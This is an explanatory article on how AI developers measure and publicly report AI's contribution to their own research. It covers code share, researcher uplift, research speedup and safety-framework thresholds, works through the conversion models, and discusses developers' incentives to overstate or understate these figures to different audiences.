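# Developer incentives to overstate or understate AI's contribution to their own research

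## What developers report about AI's role in their research, and to whom

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most advanced AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some of the companies publish figures for how much this helps. The figures matter for safety because faster AI research brings dangerous capabilities sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. They also matter commercially because they suggest how well a company's products work and how quickly they will improve.

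Figures published by a single company can seem to conflict. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2024. Two months later, in a report on the risks of its models, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Both statements can be true, because writing code is only one part of research, and research is also limited by things that more code can't supply, above all computing power.

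### What the figures measure

Developers' reports on AI's role in their research use five different quantities. To see how they differ, suppose a restaurant buys a vegetable-chopping machine for the test kitchen where it develops new recipes.

*Code share* is the percentage of an AI developer's new or merged code that AI wrote. Favaro and Clark put Anthropic's at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code for Google. Code share doesn't measure speed, since engineers who wait while AI writes the code may finish no sooner than if they had written it themselves.

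The number of chopped vegetables per cook may meanwhile rise eightfold. The equivalent measure in AI research is the *code output multiple*, which is how many times as much code each contributor produces as in a stated earlier period.

Cooks also taste, plan menus and throw out failures, so preparing eight times as many vegetables might make each cook only two or three times as useful. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work one researcher does in a given time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* illustrates an uplift of four with a company that would be just as happy to give up its AI if its staff could somehow do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as typing. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, started from Anthropic's eightfold figure and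 concluded that coding agents alone probably give the company's researchers an uplift of more than two.

*Research speedup* is the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's research as a whole, including time spent waiting for the chips that run experiments. It will usually be smaller than researcher uplift, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run, however quickly researchers work. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI's effect on its overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling. The statement appeared in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safety findings). Kwa thinks this statement and the higher estimate of uplift probably just refer to different quantities.

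The *pace of capability progress* is how fast a developer's models improve overall, through better methods and more training compute together. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that this pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic. The main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. News coverage quickly loses the distinction between faster model improvement and faster research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before, a phrase that would describe a research speedup just as well.

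Converting any of these quantities into another requires assumptions about how much of their day researchers spend on code and how heavily research depends on compute. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks the automation of AI research perfectly, and they recommend combining several.

### Why nobody can read AI's contribution off the data

A company can count code share and code output from its own records, apart from some gaps, but a claim that AI has sped up research is about cause. Supporting it requires *counterfactual attribution*, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

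For small tasks, an experiment can measure AI's contribution. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without. As Kwa recounts, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the experiment has become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, which would lower its estimate of how much AI speeds up work.

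Nobody can run such a trial on a whole laboratory, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI. Comparing the company with its own past does not isolate AI's effect either, since over the same months it hires people, buys chips and finds better methods, any of which could make its models improve faster. METR, which faced this problem in its assessment, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, though the people who made it had seen a great deal of internal data.

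Developers must also choose what to compare AI's contribution with. Favaro and Clark report that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work. By that estimate, AI saved four years. But Favaro and Clark offer the case as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, and compared with leaving the work undone, the gain is only the value of the fixes. The two comparisons can give very different results. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their AI tools, the median respondent reported a threefold change in speed, while the median changes in the value of the work were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

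### Safety frameworks and threshold determinations

Whether the answer is 1.8 or 2.2 makes a large difference under a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer names certain levels of capability in advance and states what it will do when a model reaches them. Many of these levels concern misuse, such as help with making weapons. A *research-automation threshold* is the level of AI-driven AI research at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or reviews. Anthropic sets its threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

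A *threshold determination* is the developer's formal finding that a model has or has not crossed such a line. The developer makes this finding under rules that it wrote and can revise. For instance, Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

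To determine whether AI's speedup of research has crossed a threshold, a developer has to turn an uncertain estimate into a yes or no. The available data may not distinguish a speedup of 1.9 from one of 2.1, even when the threshold lies between them. Anthropic reports its findings in system cards and in its Risk Reports, periodic reports on its models' risks that it publishes with redactions. Occasionally an outside body checks these findings in an *external review*, a published assessment by people who have seen non-public evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed about the threshold, and thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

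### Who reads the figures

Most of a developer's readers treat a high number for AI's contribution to its research as good news, but the people who apply a safety framework treat it as a reason for caution.

| Audience | What they use the figure for | Which figure suits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Judging how fast the company will advance | Large |
| Customers | Judging whether its coding tools work | Large |
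| Recruits | Choosing where they can achieve most | Large, unless it suggests that the job will soon disappear |
| Staff | Judging their own output and their future | Mostly large, with the same worry |
| Safety reviewers | Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold | Small |
| Regulators | Deciding whether to step in | Small, unless the developer wants new rules |
| Rival developers | Learning what works and how hard to push | None, or a vague one |

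The entries describe incentives and are not evidence that anyone has distorted a figure. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its eightfold and 80% figures just as the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, prepared to go public. The timing is consistent with the incentive, but also with Anthropic simply publishing the data when it had them. The incentive is more straightforward with customers, because Anthropic sells Claude Code, the tool behind the figures, and the code Claude writes for the company also demonstrates that product.

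It is harder to tell whether developers have more reason to overstate or understate AI's contribution when the audience is staff or regulators. Anthropic's employees build the models and presumably like to hear that they work, but Favaro and Clark quote one who described days of thinking that "nothing I do matters". A large figure can also bring unwelcome attention from regulators. After METR's assessment came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Yet Favaro and Clark used their large figures to argue that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and small figures would have weakened that argument.

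Developers have an incentive to tell their rivals less. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. This motive is reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

A developer also cannot keep these audiences separate. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its research-automation threshold. A prospective shareholder could take that sentence as a warning about risk or a forecast of very rapid progress, and safety reviewers could read it too.

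### Four ways a figure can mislead

The simplest way for a developer to misrepresent AI's contribution is to make a false statement. A developer that said AI wrote 80% of its code when its own records showed 50% would be lying or careless, and anyone with access to the records could prove the figure wrong.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration from AI at "less than two". METR worked from figures in the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The published wording was accurate on that indicator, but a true figure can still mislead if a developer selects or phrases it for the impression it will leave. Such choices can also make AI's contribution look larger. Favaro and Clark gave the eightfold figure near the top of their essay and only further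 down called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. For the share of code written by AI, though, they used the stricter count of lines merged to production rather than the higher figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders had given, which included scripts and experimental code. Intent is very hard to establish in cases like these, and readers can be misled even when the developer meant well.

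Honest error is probably more common than deliberate overstatement or understatement. The programmers in METR's trial had no reason to flatter the AI tools, yet they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Incentives affect how long an error lasts, since people tend to recheck a number that causes them trouble and accept one that pleases them. Small errors survive this way. Favaro and Clark, for example, give the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2024 in one passage and as "2021-2025" in another, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. Larger errors may survive too. If AI uses more lines of code than a person would for the same function, the eightfold figure overstates the gain. Kwa points out that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly resolve this question, but outsiders do not have those data, and the company has no pressing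 commercial reason to run the analysis.

A developer that publishes nothing about AI's role in its research makes no false claim, but readers may assume from the missing figure that AI had no effect. Readers can also miss a lot of progress when models are unreleased. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, which it called "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that the results for its internal models rule out this interpretation.

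Most of the public record on all of these questions comes from Anthropic because it discloses the most. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a good deal that it "did not have to disclose", some of it alarming, but only on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. More disclosure gives critics more to find fault with, so the number of known problems with Anthropic's estimates is not evidence that other developers' estimates are better.

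Outsiders studying those other developers often have to rely on public information. Epoch AI, a research group, studied OpenAI through the public code repository of Codex, its coding tool. The researchers had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change alone and without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing fraction of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This is useful evidence about coding on one project, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research overall.

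## How the same internal data yield speedup figures from 1.4 to 8

Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per contributor for the second quarter of 2026. Under assumptions that researchers have defended in public, that increase implies that AI has sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models by a factor of only 1.4. The table below shows the results of this three-step calculation, first taking the code at face value and then assuming that AI uses 1.83 lines where a person would have used one.

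| Quantity | How to get it | Code at face value | If AI code is wordier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output multiple | Count merged lines per contributor | 8 | 4.4 |
| Researcher uplift | Take the square root | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| Research speedup | Raise to the power 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| Pace of capability progress | Average with 1 | 1.39 | 1.25 |

Every row after the first depends on an assumption about how research works, and counting Anthropic's code more carefully would not show whether any of those assumptions is correct.

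### The baseline behind the eightfold figure

Accounts of the eightfold figure use different baselines, as do passages within Anthropic's own essay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses 2024, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. These baselines are equivalent because code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. Including 2025, as one passage of the essay does, would raise the baseline, but not by much. Kwa puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level. Even if output had been that high all year, the five-year average would be 1.3 times the flat level (counting each year equally), and eight times that average would be about ten times the 2024 level.

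The essay also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer". Kwa points out that the figure is an average, total code divided by the number of contributors, and doesn't describe the median contributor. A few people running many coding agents at once could account for much of the increase. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor, which here means anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. If salespeople started writing small scripts, for example, they would probably lower the average.

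Anthropic concedes that the figure overstates productivity because lines of code measure quantity over quality. It adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason for padding. These points don't establish how large the overstatement is, which Kwa tried to work out in July 2026.

### From code to researcher uplift

If a researcher produces eight times as much code and does everything else at the old speed, how much more research gets done? Kwa's answer uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. The inputs here are code and all the other work that researchers do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

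research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Each doubling of code makes the researcher about 1.41 times as productive, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

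Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had instead spent 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.87, and at 70% it would be 4.29. Because the cube root of 8 is 2, the conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 fails if coding used to take up less than a third of the job.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep dividing their time as they did before. In practice they might not. In the restaurant with the chopping machine, cooks might chop less and spend the time tasting, or they might invent dishes that use more vegetables. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), in which a number called σ describes how easily code can stand in for other work:

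U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the special case where σ is 1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ or g, but the eightfold increase in code limits the possible combinations.

If code is a poor substitute for other work, with σ at 0.5, researchers shift their time towards whatever is now holding them back, and coding falls from half of their day to 17%. For total code to rise eightfold, AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, with σ at 2, coding rises to 83% of their day, and AI needs to make each hour only 4.8 times as productive. The uplift is almost the same in both cases, 2.75 in the first and 2.91 in the second, despite the large differences in how researchers spend their time and how productive AI makes each hour of coding.

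This agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.39, very close to the reported 8. If Anthropic's code output multiple reached 20, the estimate would depend heavily on σ, and we could infer much less about uplift from the formula. The agreement also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa concedes that they may not, for instance because writing code with AI is fun.

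AI probably also helps more with routine, low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa modelled this by assuming that AI's speedup of high-stakes code is the cube root of its speedup of low-stakes code. If each kind took up half of coding time before AI, for example, an eightfold increase in total code would imply speedups of about 23 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Under this model, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time went on low-stakes code before AI.

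Adjusting for the wordiness of AI code can lower the estimate further. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central estimate but calls it "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.09, and the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

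Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because of when the increase happened. Code per contributor went from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the old ones. This argument is reasonable, but Kwa also notes that if people produce code too quickly to read it, the code may become bloated even when the model's habits have not changed.

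Some of the new code may also be of little use. Kwa describes METR staff generating things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thought this was a more serious problem than Kwa did. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6.

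Other considerations push the estimate up. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22 rather than 2.83. Weighing all of this, Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

An experiment can avoid counting lines. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who ran the pilot, randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8. Both groups had AI, so this figure measures the gain from one model to a later one and is not comparable with Kwa's 2.5, which measures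 the gain over having no coding agents. The task also suits AI unusually well. Anthropic describes its models as superhuman at optimising code towards a fixed goal, which much research lacks.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested a formula for this that has the same form as Kwa's, with researchers' work and computing power for experiments as the two inputs:

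research speedup = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if a company's researchers became four times as fast and its compute for experiments also quadrupled, its research would go four times as fast. If compute stays the same, only the first term changes. Raising 2.83 to the power 0.55 gives a research speedup of 1.77, the figure Kwa reports for Anthropic.

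Greenblatt is uncertain about the exponents and considers values for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same uplift of 2.83 produces a research speedup of 1.37 with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.07 with 0.7. Whether AI appears to have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research therefore depends on the exponent chosen, and no published measurement at Anthropic settles which one is right.

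The last step, estimating the pace of capability progress, has to account for training compute as well as better methods. Even if AI helps researchers find better methods faster, it does not directly get chips delivered faster.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company whose pace had doubled would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. These numbers are illustrative and are not an estimate of how much compute really contributes.

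Now suppose AI has made research 1.77 times as fast. In one year the company makes 1.77 normal years' worth of progress on methods, a gain of 3^1.77, or about 7. Training compute still grows threefold, so the total gain is 21-fold, well above the usual 9 but far below 81. That would have taken 1.39 years at the old pace, so capability progress is now 1.39 times as fast. Averaging 1.77 for methods and 1 for compute gives the same result more quickly, since each supplies half of normal progress.

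The even split is an illustration, and other splits are defensible. Greenblatt thinks methods supply about two-thirds of progress and training compute one-third. On that assumption, the same research speedup multiplies the pace of progress by 1.51.

All of these figures are for a fixed amount of experiment compute, but that compute is growing quickly. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6 annually without any help from AI. In a more extreme case that Kwa gives, compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of 2, and a company could truthfully describe the situation with either number.

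Dividing the credit is harder still if AI is the reason for buying the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion. In the worked example, 2.83 times as much compute would raise the research speedup from 1.77 to 2.83. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for such an expansion reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. The right way to divide the credit depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to restrict research compute would want to know how much the chips contribute. Someone asking how fast Anthropic would be moving if it had never had AI assistance might also give AI some credit for the chips, because the company might have bought fewer without it.

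### How much uplift a doubling would need

Because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, people also work backwards to calculate how much researcher uplift would be needed to reach it.

In the 3×/3× example, the company needs an 81-fold gain in a year. Training compute supplies a factor of 3, which leaves 27 for better methods. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of progress on methods in one year. With Greenblatt's exponent, tripling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 7.4. If AI helped only with coding, code output would then have to rise about 54-fold by Kwa's formula, far more than the eightfold figure.

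Published estimates of the uplift needed are mostly lower, and differ by a factor of about three:

| Source | What has to double | How much faster methods must improve | Exponent for labour | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Speed of research | 2 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | Pace of capability progress | 2.5 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| The 3×/3× example | Pace of capability progress | 3 | 0.55 | 7.4 |
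| Cotra, when the acceleration begins | Pace of capability progress | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months | Pace of capability progress | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | About 10 |

Kwa's figure is the lowest because it is the uplift needed to double the speed of research and doesn't account for progress from training compute. Kwa still applies it to the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which looks like a mistake because Anthropic defines that threshold by the models' overall capabilities and warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Greenblatt uses the same exponent but accounts for training compute, which raises the required uplift to 5.3. The 3×/3× example gives training compute a larger role, which raises the requirement further.

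Cotra began with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and asked what this implied about the researchers. She estimated that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it were uncertain. She assumed that researchers' work and experiment compute matter about equally, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, so squaring the range gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 noticeably lowers the upper end, since tripling the speed of research then takes an uplift of 7.4 instead of 9.

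Her final figure of about 10, unlike the other figures, accounts for each new improvement taking more work than the last, because researchers tend to find the easier ones first. Normally, a company keeps up by hiring more people and buying more chips. When AI doubles the pace, the company uses up the easy improvements sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep the pace from falling back. Kwa's and Greenblatt's figures describe a single moment, whereas Cotra estimated the uplift needed after several months of faster progress. She calls the result very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

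Calculating uplift from the pace turns small differences in pace into large differences in uplift. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the pace as about 1.3 to 3. If AI had caused all the acceleration, that range would imply an uplift of 2.4 to 19 under the 3×/3× example.

Anthropic has used a much higher requirement than any in the table. According to Redwood Research, the company said in its system card for Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. It had just reported a fourfold uplift from a staff survey, so the requirement would be about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and thought that a true uplift of 40 would make progress much more than twice as fast. He suggested Anthropic might have meant that survey answers would have to reach 40 before the pace doubled, because the survey did not measure uplift in any precise sense.

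It is possible, however, to derive a requirement of about 40. If the exponent is 0.3, the lowest that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and training compute supplies half of progress, the required uplift is about 39. Raising the exponent to 0.7 lowers the required uplift to 4.8. A developer could therefore choose the lower exponent to appear far from its threshold, or the higher one to appear close to it. Outsiders can judge that choice only if the developer publishes the model it used, as Greenblatt asked Anthropic to do.

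### Fifteen percent and one hundred percent in the same month

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were providing "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", or a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. The same month, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that included estimates from 16 members of its technical staff of how much the model raised their productivity. The median estimate was a 100% increase, or a factor of 2, and the mean was 152%. Individual estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, or factors of 1.3 to 8.

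Amodei and the median staff member could both have been right. Amodei seems to have borrowed the term total factor productivity from economics, where it means how much an organisation produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The staff were estimating their own productivity. If we treat their median of 2 as researcher uplift, Greenblatt's exponent gives a research speedup of 1.46, and the 3×/3× example converts that speedup to a pace of 1.23, only slightly above Amodei's range.

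The code figures give a similar result. In the last quarter of 2025, when Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably already had access to Opus 4.6, code per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline. By the same three steps, that implies an uplift of 1.58, a research speedup of 1.29 and a pace of 1.14. The staff's median is somewhat higher than 1.58, but the staff may have been answering a different question. Greenblatt distinguishes uplift from how much longer it would take to do last week's work without AI. The second number can be much larger because people with AI choose more of the tasks it does well.

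The setting of the interview may also have affected which quantity Amodei chose. Patel had asked why, if coding models made AI companies so much more productive, no company had turned the best one into a lasting lead. A small figure helped to answer that question, and Amodei said the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier, too little to matter, and was only now becoming one of several factors that did. A few minutes earlier, when Patel brought up the trial in which AI had slowed programmers down, Amodei had insisted that the tools "make us a lot more productive". The two remarks are compatible, but hearing only one would give a listener a very different idea of AI's role at Anthropic than hearing only the other.

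Amodei gave a higher estimate in June 2026, the month Anthropic published the eightfold code figure. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg, he estimated that AI had increased total factor productivity by 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year earlier. In February, though, he had put the speedup in the summer of 2025 at about 5%.

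## Why fundraising, sales and recruiting reward large figures

When executives talk publicly about AI's role in their own companies, they usually cite the share of code that AI writes. Their listeners are often potential investors, customers or employees, and each group has its own reason to be impressed.

### What each audience infers

An investor who hears that AI writes most of a developer's code may conclude that the developer's lead will compound. Better models help build still better ones, which bring in revenue to buy more chips, so a company slightly ahead today could be far ahead in a few years. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, made a related case in May 2026 on the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best*. A summary of the episode (*Krishna Rao*, Invest Like the Best, 2026) lists three uses for Anthropic's chips: developing models, speeding up the company's own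 work and serving customers. According to the summary, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months because each new model opened up new markets.

However, a compounding lead would require a large research speedup, and AI can write a large share of a company's code without producing one. In February, Amodei said no AI company had gained a lasting lead because the speedup from coding models had until recently been too small to matter.

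A developer's use of its own product shows customers that the product can handle hard engineering. A coding agent that can handle the systems for training advanced AI models can probably handle a retailer's website. The market is large enough to make such a demonstration valuable. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of that spending.

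Internal use can also be a real test of a tool. Anthropic gives new features of Claude Code to its own staff first and releases only those they keep using, according to notes by the software developer Simon Willison. According to the same notes, Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack, now completes 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes. But a customer's engineers won't work alongside the tool's makers, so they may get less out of it.

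Recruits can read a large figure as a promise of more output and more computing power per person. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reported that the company's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Few universities could match that. Rao also addressed the worry that the job would soon disappear. TechSpot reported him saying that Claude's effect on productivity had led Anthropic to hire a lot more people, and that "even as we grow the team, those people are more productive".

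### Four code shares in seven weeks

In the spring of 2026, three executives and one company essay gave prominent code shares.

| Who | When and where | Words used | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | April 20, at AI Ascent, a conference run by an investment firm | "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" | Programmers' code in general |
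| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | April 22, at Cloud Next, a conference for Google's cloud customers | "75% of all new code" | New code across all of Google |
| Krishna Rao, finance chief of Anthropic | May 13, on an investing podcast | "90 plus percent of our code" | Not defined |
| Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* | June 4, on its website | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Lines merged to production |

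The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) cites Business Insider for the claim in its title. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman gives the figure while advising start-up founders to adopt coding agents, and he refers to "your code". Earlier in April he had described the same change on a podcast as models going from about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%, which is a share of tasks rather than of code. The Next Web also quoted him as saying "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI, which suggests a high share at OpenAI but isn't a measurement.

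Brockman spoke at an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, so at least one investor was listening. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes the guests as more than 150 founders and researchers, many of whom were more likely to buy OpenAI's coding tool than its shares. Brockman also told them that OpenAI's business was to acquire computing power and resell it at a margin, and that it did not have enough. The Next Web points out that the company had raised $122 billion in 2026 and was preparing to go public, and argues that claims like his help to justify the spending. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing and the host.

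Google was open about its commercial purpose. In Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), Pichai cited the 75% figure as an example of the company being "customer zero" for its own technologies, which he said helped it build better ones for cloud customers. The keynote also gave investors a spending forecast. Capacity (2026) reported that Pichai expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, up from $31 billion in 2022.

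The 75% of new code that is AI-generated is a figure for all of Google, including products that have little to do with AI research, so it is almost no evidence of how fast Google DeepMind is working. The share has risen rapidly, from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai also said that agents and engineers together had finished one complicated code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor called such time comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check".

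A memorable figure for AI's share of code can circulate for months. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still reporting Pichai's April figure in late October. The article compared it with a survey by Sonar, a software company, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The survey's percentage is lower than Google's even though its definition is broader and includes code that people wrote with AI's help.

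Business Today (2026) quoted Rao's full statement as "90 plus percent of our code is actually written by Claude Code". It came during what TechSpot called a "bragging-rights fight". Airbnb's chief executive had claimed 60%, and Microsoft's had given 20% to 30% for some projects. Chime, a financial technology company, had reported a rise from 29% to 84% in four months. Some of these companies counted new code, some counted code that reached customers, and some included any code that AI had assisted with.

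Three weeks after the podcast, Anthropic published its lower figure of more than 80%, which leaves out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic thinks this figure is conservative even for merged code, because its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps and the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

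The 90% figure began as a prediction by Amodei, who said in a March 2025 interview that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction for Anthropic's own code only, the interpretation most generous to Amodei.

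By then Amodei had twice suggested that his forecast had been right. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and complained that people had thought the forecast was wrong because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei replied, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported his first answer but left out this qualification.

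Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had probably failed. By its estimate, AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and the company-wide average was "more like 50%". The share would be closer to 90% only if the count included all code of any use, such as single-use scripts. These estimates draw partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers cannot check them, but they fit what the company later published about scripts and experimental code.

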